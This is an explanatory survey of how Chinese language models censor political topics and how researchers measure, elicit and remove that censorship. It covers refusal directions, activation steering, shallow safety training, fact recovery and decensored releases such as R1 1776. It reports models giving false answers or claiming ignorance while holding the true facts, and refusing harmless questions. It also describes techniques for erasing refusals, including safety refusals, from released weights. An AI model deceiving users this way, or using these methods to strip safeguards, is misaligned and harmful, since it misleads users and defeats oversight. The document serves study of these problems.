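Almost every refusal of a sensitive prompt came with skipped reasoning. On harmful requests, by contrast, the models skipped their reasoning only 2% to 5% of the time, although they refused 7% to 26%. Thought suppression thus seems to be tied to politics much more than to harm. It also accompanies soft censorship, since many of the answers in the last column followed the government's position. (Naseh and colleagues found almost no censorship in distilled R1 models in English. The two groups used different prompts, and the settings that start the reasoning section can also change how often a model skips it.)

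Cyberey and Evans found a separate vector for thought suppression in the 7B model. A prompt's position along this vector predicted whether the model would skip its reasoning, and shifting the model's internal activity in the opposite direction made it reason again. In one example, the model's answer about Taiwan stated the official position without any shift. With a moderate shift, the answer described the question as complex, and with a stronger one it described Taiwan as an independent nation. The last answer doesn't necessarily show how the model would respond without the restriction, because a strong enough shift could also impose an opinion.

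Skipped reasoning doesn't by itself explain why these models refuse. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, tested this on a 70B Llama model distilled from R1. In a balanced set of 300 refusals and non-refusals, the model had skipped its reasoning in 96% of the refusals. But only 60% of the replies with skipped reasoning were refusals. Because the set was balanced, this means the model also skipped its reasoning in about 64% of the non-refusals. Some of those were short harmless answers, and others were longer statements of the official line.

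Rager and colleagues then forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions that it normally answered. It refused three, including one about types of tea. They also compared the model's scores for "Sorry" and "Okay" as the first word of the answer. The gap between the scores was 3.43 times as large without reasoning as with it. They took this to mean that the model was more inclined to refuse without reasoning, but that follows only if "Sorry" scored higher than "Okay" in both conditions.

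So skipping the reasoning has little effect on its own, at least on harmless questions. It might matter more on sensitive ones, where the model is already close to refusing. The simplest account of both studies is that recognising a sensitive subject leads the model to skip its reasoning and also to refuse or give a stock answer.

### Separating political refusals from safety refusals

*Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) reports a case where a model's political censorship was lifted without making it more willing to help with crimes, which would be impossible if the model used one mechanism for everything it refuses. The researchers, who work at Multiverse Computing, a company that develops AI models, mainly studied Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking. They shifted the model's internal activity as it wrote, without changing its weights, and measured refusals on 340 political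 prompts about China and 100 harmful requests.

| Model and method | Political refusals, before → after | Refusals of harmful requests, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 80B, best method | 92.35% → 23.82% | 99% → 99% |
| 80B, plain difference of averages | 92.35% → 33.24% | 99% → 81% |
| 4B reasoning model, best method | 81.47% → 34.71% | 98% → 78% |
| 4B chat model, best method | 89.12% → 32.65% | 99% → 55% |

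For the political prompts, an automated judge counted propaganda, changes of subject and omissions as refusals, along with apologies, so the fall in the first row includes some soft censorship. This fall doesn't show that the new answers were true, since a model can keep stating falsehoods after it stops refusing. García-Ferrero and colleagues consider a refusal rate below 30% to 40% to be full removal, because some of the prompts could be read as incitement to insurrection.

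The first row shows that this model's activity contains enough information to tell the two kinds of refusal apart, so a different political policy doesn't have to make it less safe. García-Ferrero and colleagues tried eight combinations of method and training prompts on the large model, and only one separated the two cleanly. With the other seven, the model refused between 81% and 92% of harmful requests. The successful combination used a wider range of prompts and gave less weight to directions in which the model's activity already varied a lot across prompts it answered. It also lowered the model's score on a set of hard engineering questions from 76.9% to 67.7%.

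The separation was poor in the two smaller models. García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest that small models represent all refusals in much the same way, while a large one has the capacity to distinguish them. This is plausible, but they tested only one large model, and it also differs from the small ones in design. The 100 harmful requests are also a limited check, because any model should refuse them, and a model could become laxer on borderline requests without its score changing.

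The same technique can add restrictions. Pushing the large model towards refusal raised its refusal rate on questions about world politics from 25% to as much as 72%, while refusals of general prompts rose modestly. When the researchers tried to reach 100%, the model refused most general prompts as well.

Frank measured the cosine of the angle between the political and safety directions. A cosine of 1 means that the two directions are the same, and 0 means that they are at right angles. In four of five models, the cosine stayed close to 0 at nearly every layer. In the fifth, GLM-4, it reached 0.93 in an early layer. But it was only 0.16 when Frank derived the political direction from a broader set of prompts, so the overlap may be limited to certain subjects.

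These comparisons also need plenty of data. An earlier estimate of the cosine for Yi, based on eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, was 0.83. With 120 pairs, the estimate was 0.06.

Even when the two directions are at right angles, the mechanisms may not be independent, because later layers transform the activity in complicated ways and a change along one direction can affect the other. This may be happening in Qwen3-8B, where the cosine is about 0.05. Erasing its safety direction seemed to weaken political censorship, which it shouldn't do if the two were fully separate. Frank reports that it removed the censorship, but that is too strong, since 35% of the 48 answers were still refusals and 23% were evasive.

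### One direction or several

The claim that a single direction controls refusal has not held up in its simplest form. An early hint came from the original work, in which Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama 2 7B. The model then complied with 79.9% of a set of harmful requests without its usual system prompt, but with only 22.6% when the prompt was included. Something other than the removed direction could evidently still produce refusals.

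Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. They wanted directions that produce refusals when added and stop them when erased, while leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged. They found several that work independently of each other. They also found cones of directions, where mixing a few basic directions in any positive proportions gives another direction that controls refusal.

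The directions found by optimisation were also more precise. Erasing one lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 63.1 to 60.0, whereas erasing the usual direction, a difference of averages, lowered it to 58.7. The usual direction apparently includes something besides refusal.

A model can also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, for example because a question is missing information or because it can't perform a task. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, 2026) calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, none of them political. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles. The exact angles are uncertain because each direction came from only 32 prompts of each type, fewer than the 60 to 90 pairs Frank recommends.

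Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, and the choice of direction mostly affected the wording, which ranged from a statement of policy to a request for more detail. Erasing was more selective, because removing the safety direction sharply reduced safety refusals, but the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete or impossible requests.

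A single direction can involve every coordinate. If we turned the axes of the two-dimensional example by 45 degrees, the refusal direction would have equal parts of both coordinates and would still be a single direction. So another argument that García-Ferrero and colleagues make against a single refusal direction doesn't work. They conclude that refusal must be spread over many dimensions because the ten largest numbers in their steering vector make up only 1.9% of its total size.

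A restriction can be fragile even if the model has many refusal directions. If any one of them is enough to shift the model's refusals, a person with access to its internal activity needs to find only one. Several independent directions do make it less likely that erasing one removes every kind of refusal.

### The first words of an answer

Post-training also seems to act mostly on the beginning of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started its reply with a refusal phrase, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that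 people who apologise and decline seldom go on to help. Safety training can therefore succeed by making the apology more likely and changing little else.

To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues compared the two models token by token over a set of harmful answers. If the trained model gives a possible next token *t* the probability *p*(*t*), and the base model gives it *q*(*t*), the difference between them at that position is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

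*D* = Σ *p*(*t*) × log(*p*(*t*) / *q*(*t*))

The divergence between the trained model and the base model is zero if they agree and grows as they differ. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the trained model continued it much as the base model would. When the researchers supplied the opening of such an answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to more than 50%.

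The training examples partly explain this. People who write model replies don't usually start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through, so the examples rarely show how to recover from a bad start. Later work adds mathematical reasons. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that training adjusts early tokens more strongly because they influence everything that follows. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives the same pattern for two common training methods. It shows that the probabilities of later tokens stay close to the base model's after the first update, which keeps the following updates to those tokens small too.

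These studies concern safety refusals, but thought suppression looks similar. The first token a distilled R1 model writes after opening its reasoning section shows whether it will reason about a sensitive question. When it skips the reasoning, it often gives a stock answer.

Safety training doesn't have to be shallow, though. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much a trained model lowers the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average reduction was 3.3 with ordinary training and 9.0 with the paper's method. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a reduction of 3.3 makes a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, so the ordinary training in that comparison also affected tokens well past the opening.

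*SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models to work through safety questions, and their difference from the base model remains large throughout the reasoning and the answer. Based on the 2024 result, *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow. It moves the change to an assessment that the model writes before it answers.

A model may still recognize harm at points in an answer where it no longer refuses. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signal that an answer is unsafe grows stronger as the answer gets longer, even while the model continues to write it. If so, the weak point is the link between detecting harm and refusing, as in Frank's account of routing. Training that strengthens this link later in an answer doesn't necessarily involve more of the network, because the same direction that starts a refusal could also sustain it through the hundredth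 token.

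## Suppressed knowledge and the limits of the restriction's reach

If post-training mostly teaches a model when to refuse or recite doctrine, the facts should still be in the weights, and asking in another way may bring them out. This is likely because of how fine-tuning works. It pushes up the score of each token in the training reply in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. Once the model gives the stock reply to the example questions with near certainty, 1 − *p* is close to zero and the weights almost stop changing, even if the model can still state the fact in response to a different request, because training never tests for that.

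People can ask a model about the Tiananmen Square massacre in many ways. They might ask directly, ask in Korean, paste in a news article to summarise, or ask whether another person's account is accurate. Each request produces different internal activity in the model, and the restriction takes effect only where that activity is similar enough to the activity on the training examples. If a developer trains on direct questions alone, the restriction will cover the other requests only if it happens to generalise to them.

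### The same questions in other languages

Naseh and colleagues started with their 10,030 prompts, all of which R1 had censored in English. They used GPT-4o to translate the prompts into three other languages and GPT-4.1 to judge R1's replies.

| Language | Censored | Open refusals, as a share of censored replies |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100% (by selection) | 2.70% |
| Chinese | 99.57% | 0.02% |
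| Korean | 81.34% | 0.00% |
| Farsi | 61.16% | 0.08% |

Some of the fall is an artefact, because R1's replies vary between runs and a second run in English would probably also have come out slightly below 100%. This variation can't explain a drop of almost 40 points in Farsi. Naseh and colleagues suggest that the rates reflect how much DeepSeek focused on each language in post-training, which is plausible, though nobody outside DeepSeek knows what the training examples were. R1's comprehension of Farsi may also be weaker.

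R1 censored three in five prompts even in Farsi, so the restriction doesn't depend on particular English or Chinese words. Open refusals nearly disappeared in translation, falling from about 270 in English to about two in Chinese, where R1 gave the stock answer instead.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, shows a sharper divide between languages. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found it highly censored in Chinese, at rates similar to those of a later version of R1, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic.

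A gap between languages doesn't by itself show censorship training, however. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models from five countries write about 74,000 passages on 14 social and political topics in 16 languages. They measured where each model's neutral passages fell between its passages for and against a position. The language of the prompt explained roughly five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model, and the models tended to shift in similar ways. Ordinary differences in training text could therefore account for some of the change in R1's political answers, but they are a less convincing explanation for how often it recites a stock paragraph, which is different from slanting an answer.

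### Summaries, translations and reasoning

Naseh and colleagues saw no censorship when they asked R1 to summarise or translate texts on sensitive subjects. They tested it on 55 English Wikipedia pages and on English translations of the 1,965 deleted articles from which they had derived their sensitive subjects.

This result is striking because the model censored its answers to nearly every direct question on the same subjects. It suggests that the restriction spread easily across subjects, unless DeepSeek had trained on all of them, but hardly at all across tasks. However, Naseh and colleagues were looking for refusals and stock answers. They don't report comparing each summary with its article, so a summary that left out the worst detail could have counted as uncensored. Summarizing is also easier than answering a question, because the facts are already in the prompt.

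Not all tasks escape the restrictions. Liu and colleagues found that four newer Chinese models refused most requests for help with peaceful political activity in China. Helping someone write a petition is closer to what a censor fears than translating an article is, and developers may have trained the models specifically on such requests.

R1's censorship of direct questions also depended heavily on its tendency to skip the written reasoning. When Naseh and colleagues made it reason first, it answered 97.86% of the 10,030 prompts, though this figure doesn't measure whether the answers were accurate. In 202 of the 215 remaining cases, R1 reasoned about the question but still withheld the answer. Rager and colleagues had found that skipping the reasoning caused few refusals of harmless questions, so the reasoning seems to matter mainly on subjects the model already treats as sensitive.

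### Related models

The restriction also varies a lot between models from the same company. DeepSeek-V3 censored only about 13% of R1's prompts and openly refused just 48, mostly about Tiananmen.

In the six smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, the rate was between 0.15% and 0.30%. DeepSeek trained them on about 800,000 samples, and a model trained on another's outputs can only pick up behaviour that those outputs contain. In the Taiwan experiment, ten censored answers among a thousand others were enough to train a restriction into a model, so the low rates suggest that few of DeepSeek's 800,000 samples were political. Naseh and colleagues think that some censored answers may have slipped into the samples, because the few refusals were mostly about Tiananmen.

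The distilled models still show some censorship despite these rates, since three of them refused far more often on Cyberey and Evans's prompts. But Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues found that the largest distilled model stated falsehoods much less often than R1, and left it out of their study for that reason. They suspect this is because it was built on a Llama model, which had no such censorship. Albergotti (2026) reports a similar contrast in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*. A DeepSeek model claimed that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while a model distilled from it said that the evidence showed "internment-type facilities".

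When Naseh and colleagues ran Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B themselves, it clearly refused just 13 of the 10,030 prompts. In one case, the model gave the date of the Tiananmen crackdown in its reasoning and said many people had died, then declined to summarise the event in its answer. Naseh and colleagues don't say how many of the other replies were stock answers. The same model was much stricter on Alibaba's own website.

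A host can use filters to block questions that the model's weights would let it answer. Reporters Without Borders questioned three of China's main chatbots for *Controlling information in the age of AI*, and none of them gave any information about the life of Liu Xiaobo. One replied with a canned suggestion to change the subject.

### Recovering the facts

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, published by Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues in March 2026, offers the best evidence that models often give false accounts even though they have learned the true ones.

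The researchers began with 960 questions that GPT-5.2 wrote on 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, Hong Kong and COVID. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers on a scale from 0 to 100, with 0 for falsehoods, 50 for a refusal and 100 for a correct answer. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores. They used ten of these to tune their methods and the other 90 for the test.

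To build a set of reference facts, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini answer each question 20 times and split its answers into single claims. They kept a claim if it appeared at least three times and Gemini 3 Flash judged it correct. This produced more than 1,500 facts, including that Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, left China in 1996.

Each censored model then answered every question ten times. A fact counted as recovered if more of the ten answers stated it than contradicted it, and as contradicted if the reverse was true. The smaller of the two main models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, recovered 26.5% of the facts.

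The researchers next fine-tuned this model on conversations about honesty in general. In one, an assistant declines to help a user game an English exam and then says whether that reply was honest. After this training, the model recovered 73.2% of the facts.

The training conversations covered subjects such as an English exam and none of the censored subjects, so they could not have taught the model facts like the year Li Hongzhi left China. Those facts must already have been in the weights. They did not come from a Western model either, since Qwen3-32B, which is itself censored, wrote the training replies. A model that has become more willing to criticise China might guess a few of the vaguer facts, but it would seldom guess names and dates correctly.

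The reason the training worked is less clear. Fine-tuning on general instructions and replies, with no special connection to honesty, also made the answers more truthful, but the benefit disappeared when DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote the replies. Perhaps almost any further training weakens the restriction a little, unless the new examples come from a model with similar restrictions. Whichever explanation is right, the model already contained the facts before the training.

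The researchers tried eight kinds of method on the two Qwen3 models. On three larger models, they tried two methods that needed only changes to the input. The table gives the result of the method that recovered the most facts from each model, which makes the results look somewhat better than if the method had been chosen in advance.

| Model | Facts recovered, before → after | Facts contradicted, before → after |
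|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 26.5% → 73.2% | 43.8% → 20.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.8% → 85.9% | 22.2% → 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% → 92.0% | 24.8% → 3.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% → 91.7% | 30.8% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% → 80.5% | 32.2% → 7.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (for comparison) | 97.8% | 0.8% |

R1 at first recovered far fewer facts than Qwen3-32B, a model about a twentieth of its size, but afterwards it recovered more, so a lack of knowledge can't explain its low initial result. The researchers didn't retrain the three larger models, so those models improved entirely because of how the question was presented to them.

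Results from two Qwen3 models support the idea that the restriction mainly covers the form of question in its training examples. Both models answered sensitive questions more truthfully after a series of other exchanges, and Qwen3-32B did so even when those exchanges were random chat. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the censorship training may be less effective in longer conversations than on a single opening question.

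The models also seem able to identify fairly well what they are supposed to censor. In a summary of the study, the researchers report that R1 and MiniMax-M2.5, while answering one sensitive question, often went on to write more questions that a Chinese system would censor, along with both the official reply and a more accurate one. Many of these questions closely resembled those in the test.

### Where recovery failed

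None of the methods removed every falsehood. After the honesty training, the smaller model still contradicted a fifth of the facts. Some methods made things worse. Telling the smaller model to be neutral and accurate raised its refusals from 17.6% to 35.4% of answers. With another way of prompting, Qwen3-32B recovered only 53.6% of the facts, down from 68.8%.

The choice of questions also limits what the percentages mean. Because a refusal scored 50 and a falsehood 0, the selection favoured questions that Qwen3-32B answered falsely over ones it always refused. The researchers say they preferred questions that the model sometimes answered falsely and sometimes truthfully. The model evidently knew something about the answers to these questions from the start, so 73% isn't an estimate of how much a censored model retains about sensitive subjects in general. The researchers expect that it would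 be easier to get the model to answer questions it always refuses, by erasing the refusal direction.

The results don't apply to every Chinese developer either. GLM, Xiaomi's MiMo and Kimi were already largely truthful on the same questions. But the study's example questions are in English, and CAISI's results suggest that Kimi might have done worse in Chinese.

### Can a censored model recognise its own false answers?

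Casademunt and colleagues also showed the two Qwen3 models their own answers, presented as another model's work, and asked whether each was accurate, unbiased and not evasive. They scored the verdicts by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of untruthful answers flagged + share of truthful answers passed)

Random guessing would score 50%. Qwen3-32B flagged 80.9% of its untruthful answers and passed 91.7% of its truthful ones, an average of 86.3%. The smaller model scored 83.2%. GPT-4.1-mini, which isn't censored this way, scored 91.8% and 96.3% on the same two sets of answers. "Almost as well as an uncensored model" is therefore a fair description of Qwen3-32B but a generous one of the smaller model, which wrongly flagged 29% of its truthful answers.

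A model can apparently produce a false account and then reject it, because judging an answer is a different task from giving one. Training a model to give stock replies to questions about Xinjiang doesn't train it to accept those replies when they appear elsewhere. The wording of the question also mattered. When the researchers instead asked the models in the same conversation whether they had just said anything inaccurate or biased, Qwen3-32B's score fell to 75.3% and the smaller model's fell to 34.4%, which is worse than guessing. The smaller model reported a fault more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones.

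The test was easier than it sounds, partly because the researchers left out ambiguous answers, although looser and stricter definitions gave broadly similar results. An answer also counted as untruthful if it scored badly for honesty and mentioned no more than half of the reference facts, even if it contained no false statement. In some cases, the models may therefore have been recognising evasion, which is easier to notice than a false date.

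The same doubt applies to another result, from classifiers that read the models' internal activity. The researchers trained these classifiers, which achieved balanced accuracies of 71.3% and 82.7% on the censored answers, on unrelated statements. They take this as evidence that the models internally represent whether their statements are true. But the classifiers could barely distinguish true answers from false ones on TruthfulQA, where they scored 0.61 and 0.53 (0.5 is chance). They may be detecting an evasive or propagandistic manner more than falsehood itself.

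### Refusals and false answers

A user can tell a refusal from an answer, and can try again after a refusal. If a model refuses a question 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of getting at least one answer in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

Asking repeatedly doesn't help in the same way if the model gives false answers, because the user can't tell which answer is true. Before any intervention, the smaller Qwen3 model contradicted 43.8% of the reference facts more often than it stated them. On those facts, a user who asked ten times and believed the majority would be wrong.

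*The CCP accidentally made great model organisms*, a forum post by Tran and Jakkli, who also worked on the Casademunt study, describes Jakkli's attempt to learn about Falun Gong only by questioning a Qwen3 model. Jakkli knew nothing about the subject beforehand. The model called Falun Gong a cult and gave fabricated examples of criminal sentences. When Jakkli pressed for honesty, it wrote "I will not lie to you" and then blamed the harm on Falun Gong itself.

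Falun Gong had tens of millions of practitioners at its peak, and international investigations have documented mass arbitrary detention and torture. Jakkli came away believing that it was a small group that caused violence, and that the state had dealt with it through ordinary prosecutions. This is one person's experience with one model, but it suggests that repeated or more insistent questions may not be enough. In a separate test, an automated investigator that already had information about the allegations of forced organ harvesting got a related Qwen3 model to discuss them.

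False ignorance can be just as hard to detect. Tran and Jakkli asked Kimi K2 what had happened to the man who drove a car into a crowd in Zhuhai in November 2024, killing 35 people. The model answered that there was no public information about his fate, and they gave up, assuming it lacked the information. An automated investigator later got the correct answer from the model, that he had been executed in January 2025. Some of the earlier confusion was probably poor recall, since Kimi K2 had also given the wrong month for the attack and added a stabbing that never happened. The researchers couldn't distinguish poor recall from concealment by looking at the model's answers.

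Removing refusals can make false answers more common. When Casademunt and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the smaller Qwen3 model, refusals fell from 17.6% of its answers to 0.6%, but the share of answers containing a falsehood rose from 45.4% to 57.8%. The model also stated more of the facts than before, but a user who saw only that it had stopped refusing could easily have concluded that the censorship was gone. In Qwen3-32B, the same change reduced both refusals and falsehoods.

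## Removing a restriction from released weights, and what remains

A user who gets around a restriction by rewording a question has to reword the next one too, and the developer can train the next version of the model to resist that wording. Someone who has the weights can remove the restriction from the model itself, and only has to do it once. Anyone can then download the decensored model and ask it questions normally.

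The developer can't undo the change. A company that hosts a closed model can replace it overnight, but releasing a stricter open-weight model doesn't change copies of the old one that people have already downloaded. Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025), in *Illusory Safety*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, point out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release or effectively restrict access to it. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) explains that the developer also doesn't learn what people ask an altered copy, because it runs on users' own computers.

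People who publish decensored models face the same problem. If their version has a fault, every copy keeps it.

### Perplexity's R1 1776

In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, released R1 1776, a retrained version of R1. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a news summary of the release, describes the method. Human experts identified about 300 subjects that China censors. Perplexity collected 40,000 prompts on these subjects in several languages, produced a factual answer to each with written reasoning in R1's style, and fine-tuned R1 on the pairs.

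Perplexity used about 130 prompts per subject. That may be far more than it needed, since 30 examples were enough to train a restriction into a much smaller model in the Taiwan experiment. But it may have needed the extra prompts, because a model has more to learn when it is trained to give a correct history than when it is trained to recite a paragraph.

According to its model page, *R1 1776*, Perplexity then tested the new model on more than 1,000 examples and had both people and language models judge whether the answers were evasive or sanitised. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that the judges found no censorship in the retrained model's answers, while the original had censored its answers to about 85% of the sensitive questions. The rate was around 5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0% for GPT-4o.

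On the same test, DeepSeek-V3's censorship rate was roughly 73%, far above the 13.4% that Naseh and colleagues found. Perplexity's judges evidently used a broader definition of censorship, or its questions were harder, so its percentages mean little outside that test.

Naseh and colleagues gave R1 1776, the retrained version of R1, all 10,030 of their prompts and found no refusals and no stock answers. Making the original R1 reason before answering still left 215 answers censored, so by this measure retraining removed the restriction more completely.

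### Accuracy after retraining

A model that answers every question may still answer some badly, so Naseh and colleagues compared R1 1776's answers with those the original R1 gave after it had been made to reason. They used 600 of their prompts, 200 each from Reddit, Twitter and the questions GPT-4o had written. When asked which answer was more accurate, GPT-4.1 chose the original R1's in 58.17% of the comparisons, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 chose it in 62.5%.

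Chance can't explain these figures. If the judges had chosen at random, 600 comparisons would have produced a result between 46% and 54% about 95% of the time. The judges preferred the original model's answers, but those answers weren't necessarily more accurate.

A model judge relies on what it learned in training unless somebody gives it a list of checked facts, and Naseh and colleagues don't describe giving their judges one. Its information about a minor Chinese dissident may be as poor as that of the models it is judging. Judges can also favour a cautious tone, a familiar structure or a longer answer. The agreement between GPT-4.1 and o3 is weaker confirmation than it looks because both come from OpenAI and may share the same gaps and biases. Since the judge had to pick one answer, a wrong date counted as much as an invented biography.

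A judge's verdict is more useful when it names a particular error, because a person can check it. R1 1776's answer to a question about Qin Yongmin, a Chinese democracy activist, described him as a former student leader of the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for constitutional government. GPT-4.1 flagged both claims as errors. He had been active since the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s, and he signed the charter but did not write it.

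Both errors make Qin more central to the famous events than he was. A model might well learn to do this if its training rewarded full and critical answers about people it knew little about. One example can't establish that explanation, but it shows that a decensored model can replace an official falsehood or a silence with a different kind of falsehood.

Naseh and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 judge whether the original R1's answer or R1 1776's was closer to one from o3-mini-high, and it chose the original R1 in 69.83% of cases. They suggest that R1 1776 may still be biased. The comparison is weak evidence of that, because it measures resemblance to a third model that may have its own slant on China.

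On this evidence, Perplexity's retraining removed the censorship without making the answers more accurate than those the original R1 could already give, and it may have made them somewhat worse. The test can't measure how much worse. People would have to check a sample of claims against sources to find out.

### Refusals that came back

Many people can't run a large model at full size, so they use a compressed copy in which each weight takes up less memory. Compression usually barely changes the answers, but Rager and colleagues found an exception in a 70B version of R1 1776. They searched for subjects the model refuses instead of using a fixed list of questions. A copy compressed from 16 bits per weight to 8 refused ten groups of subjects that the uncompressed model did not refuse. Asked to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, the compressed copy left its reasoning empty and gave R1's stock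 apology.

Perplexity's own service had the same fault. An engineer at the company confirmed that the service was running a compressed version, although the company had evaluated the uncompressed one during development. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025. (Naseh and colleagues also questioned R1 1776 through Perplexity's service and saw no censorship, so they presumably did so after the repair.)

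Rounding is a likely explanation. An 8-bit number can take 256 values, which are about 0.008 apart if a model's weights lie between −1 and 1. If retraining moved a weight from 0.110 to 0.113, both numbers would round to 0.109, so compression would cancel the change. Retraining often makes very small changes to many weights, and rounding could erase a large share of these changes while the model's broader skills survive.

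Rager and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and real compression methods are more careful than the example. Still, the compressed copy produced the same apology as R1, opening with the same words, and rounding errors alone were very unlikely to produce that text. The old response must have remained in the weights of the supposedly clean model because the retraining had outweighed it without erasing it.

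Perplexity's model page lists 12 compressed versions of the full-size R1 1776 and 11 models that others made by training it further. Any of these may behave differently from the model that passed the test, and Perplexity can't repair them.

### Three attempts on one Qwen model

More recent efforts have concentrated on Qwen3.8-27B, which Alibaba released on 14 August 2026. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, reports running it on a laptop. The hosting company Featherless (2026) lists a copy, dated the day of the release, with most of its refusals removed. Others have taken longer to remove the political censorship, and their results differ.

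Interpretic AI released its decensored version on 31 October. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports the figures from the company's model page. Interpretic asked the 145 questions compiled by Pan and Xu in Chinese and had another language model judge the answers. Of the 113 questions it classed as politically sensitive, the original model censored 98 (86.7%) and the altered model censored 4 (3.5%).

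Interpretic has an interest in these results, and nobody independent had replicated them by early November. It describes its method only as a "targeted weight edit" and has published neither a paper nor code. It also doesn't name the judge or say whether people checked a sample of the verdicts. An unreliable judge would have misjudged both versions, so the large fall is more credible than either percentage. But if Interpretic used the same judge while developing the edit, the altered model could have been tuned to that judge in particular. Interpretic also cautions that a substantive answer isn't necessarily correct.

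Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes a second altered version of the same model, released a week later. The test of this version is much easier to examine. Nous, an American company, wrote 803 prompts and took two to four required facts for each from a dated source article. The judge, Grok 4.7, wasn't told which model had written an answer. It recorded whether the answer stated, missed or contradicted each fact, and it had to quote the phrase that adopted the official line to mark an answer as propaganda. Nous has published the prompts, the facts and the judge's instructions.

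The share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 0.9%. The average fact score, on a scale from 0 to 5, rose from 2.32 to 2.98.

| Altered model | Tested by | Questions | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1776 | Perplexity | about 1,000 | about 85% censored | 0% |
| R1 1776 | Naseh and colleagues | 10,030 | 100% censored (by selection) | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Interpretic AI | 113, in Chinese | 86.7% censored | 3.5% |
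| Qwen3.8-27B | Nous Research | 803 | 22% propaganda | 0.9% |

The last two rows start from the same model, but one test found a problem in 87% of its answers and the other in 22%. Interpretic asked only about subjects likely to trigger censorship. Nous also asked about subjects such as education and the environment, and its test doesn't count refusals as propaganda because they endorse nothing. Differences between decensored models' headline percentages therefore mostly reflect differences between the tests.

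The altered model's higher fact score doesn't necessarily mean that it learned anything new. An answer that contradicts even one required fact scores zero. If all the original model's propaganda answers scored zero, the other 78% of its answers must have averaged 2.32 ÷ 0.78, or about 2.97, which is almost exactly the altered model's overall score. That assumption is too strong, because some propaganda answers state the facts while endorsing the official view. But the calculation shows that the altered model could have reached its score simply by answering sensitive questions as well as the original answered the rest.

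A score of 2.98 is also well below the maximum. Google's Gemma 4, which almost never repeated propaganda, scored 2.58, while China's GLM 5.3 scored 3.10 despite propaganda in 15% of its answers. A model's tendency to repeat the official line is partly separate from its factual knowledge.

Nous says it set out to "reinforce Western values". Its test checks whether the Chinese government's account is gone. It would detect a slant in the opposite direction only if the slant led the model to miss or contradict a required fact. The mistakes about Qin Yongmin suggest that testers should look for such a slant.

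A third attempt largely failed. *BigBubba Qwen3.8 27B LoRA*, which has a model page hosted by FriendliAI, was trained on 492 pairs and passed 19 of 29 checks. Its developer decided the improvement was too small to justify releasing a full model, and warned others to expect the censorship of Tiananmen questions to survive this kind of training.

The retrained model passed leading questions about Falun Gong and the camps in Xinjiang but failed neutrally worded questions on both. The developer concludes that the restriction depends on how a question is worded as well as on its subject, which agrees with the evidence that restrictions cover the forms of question used in training. Someone who tested the model only with leading questions would have declared it decensored, although a curious person with no opinion on Falun Gong is more likely to ask the neutral question.

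The developer blames the failure on the model rather than the training data. But if the results from Interpretic and Nous hold up, the restriction can be removed from this model, and 492 pairs used in this way were too few or too weak to remove it.

### The same weakness in safety refusals

Refusals meant to prevent harm are no harder to remove than censorship. Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned four models on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. One was an open-weight 70B model distilled from R1. The others were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, closed models that their owners allowed customers to fine-tune. Customers of these services send training examples to the company, which may screen them. The company then trains and hosts the altered copy, and customers never receive the weights.

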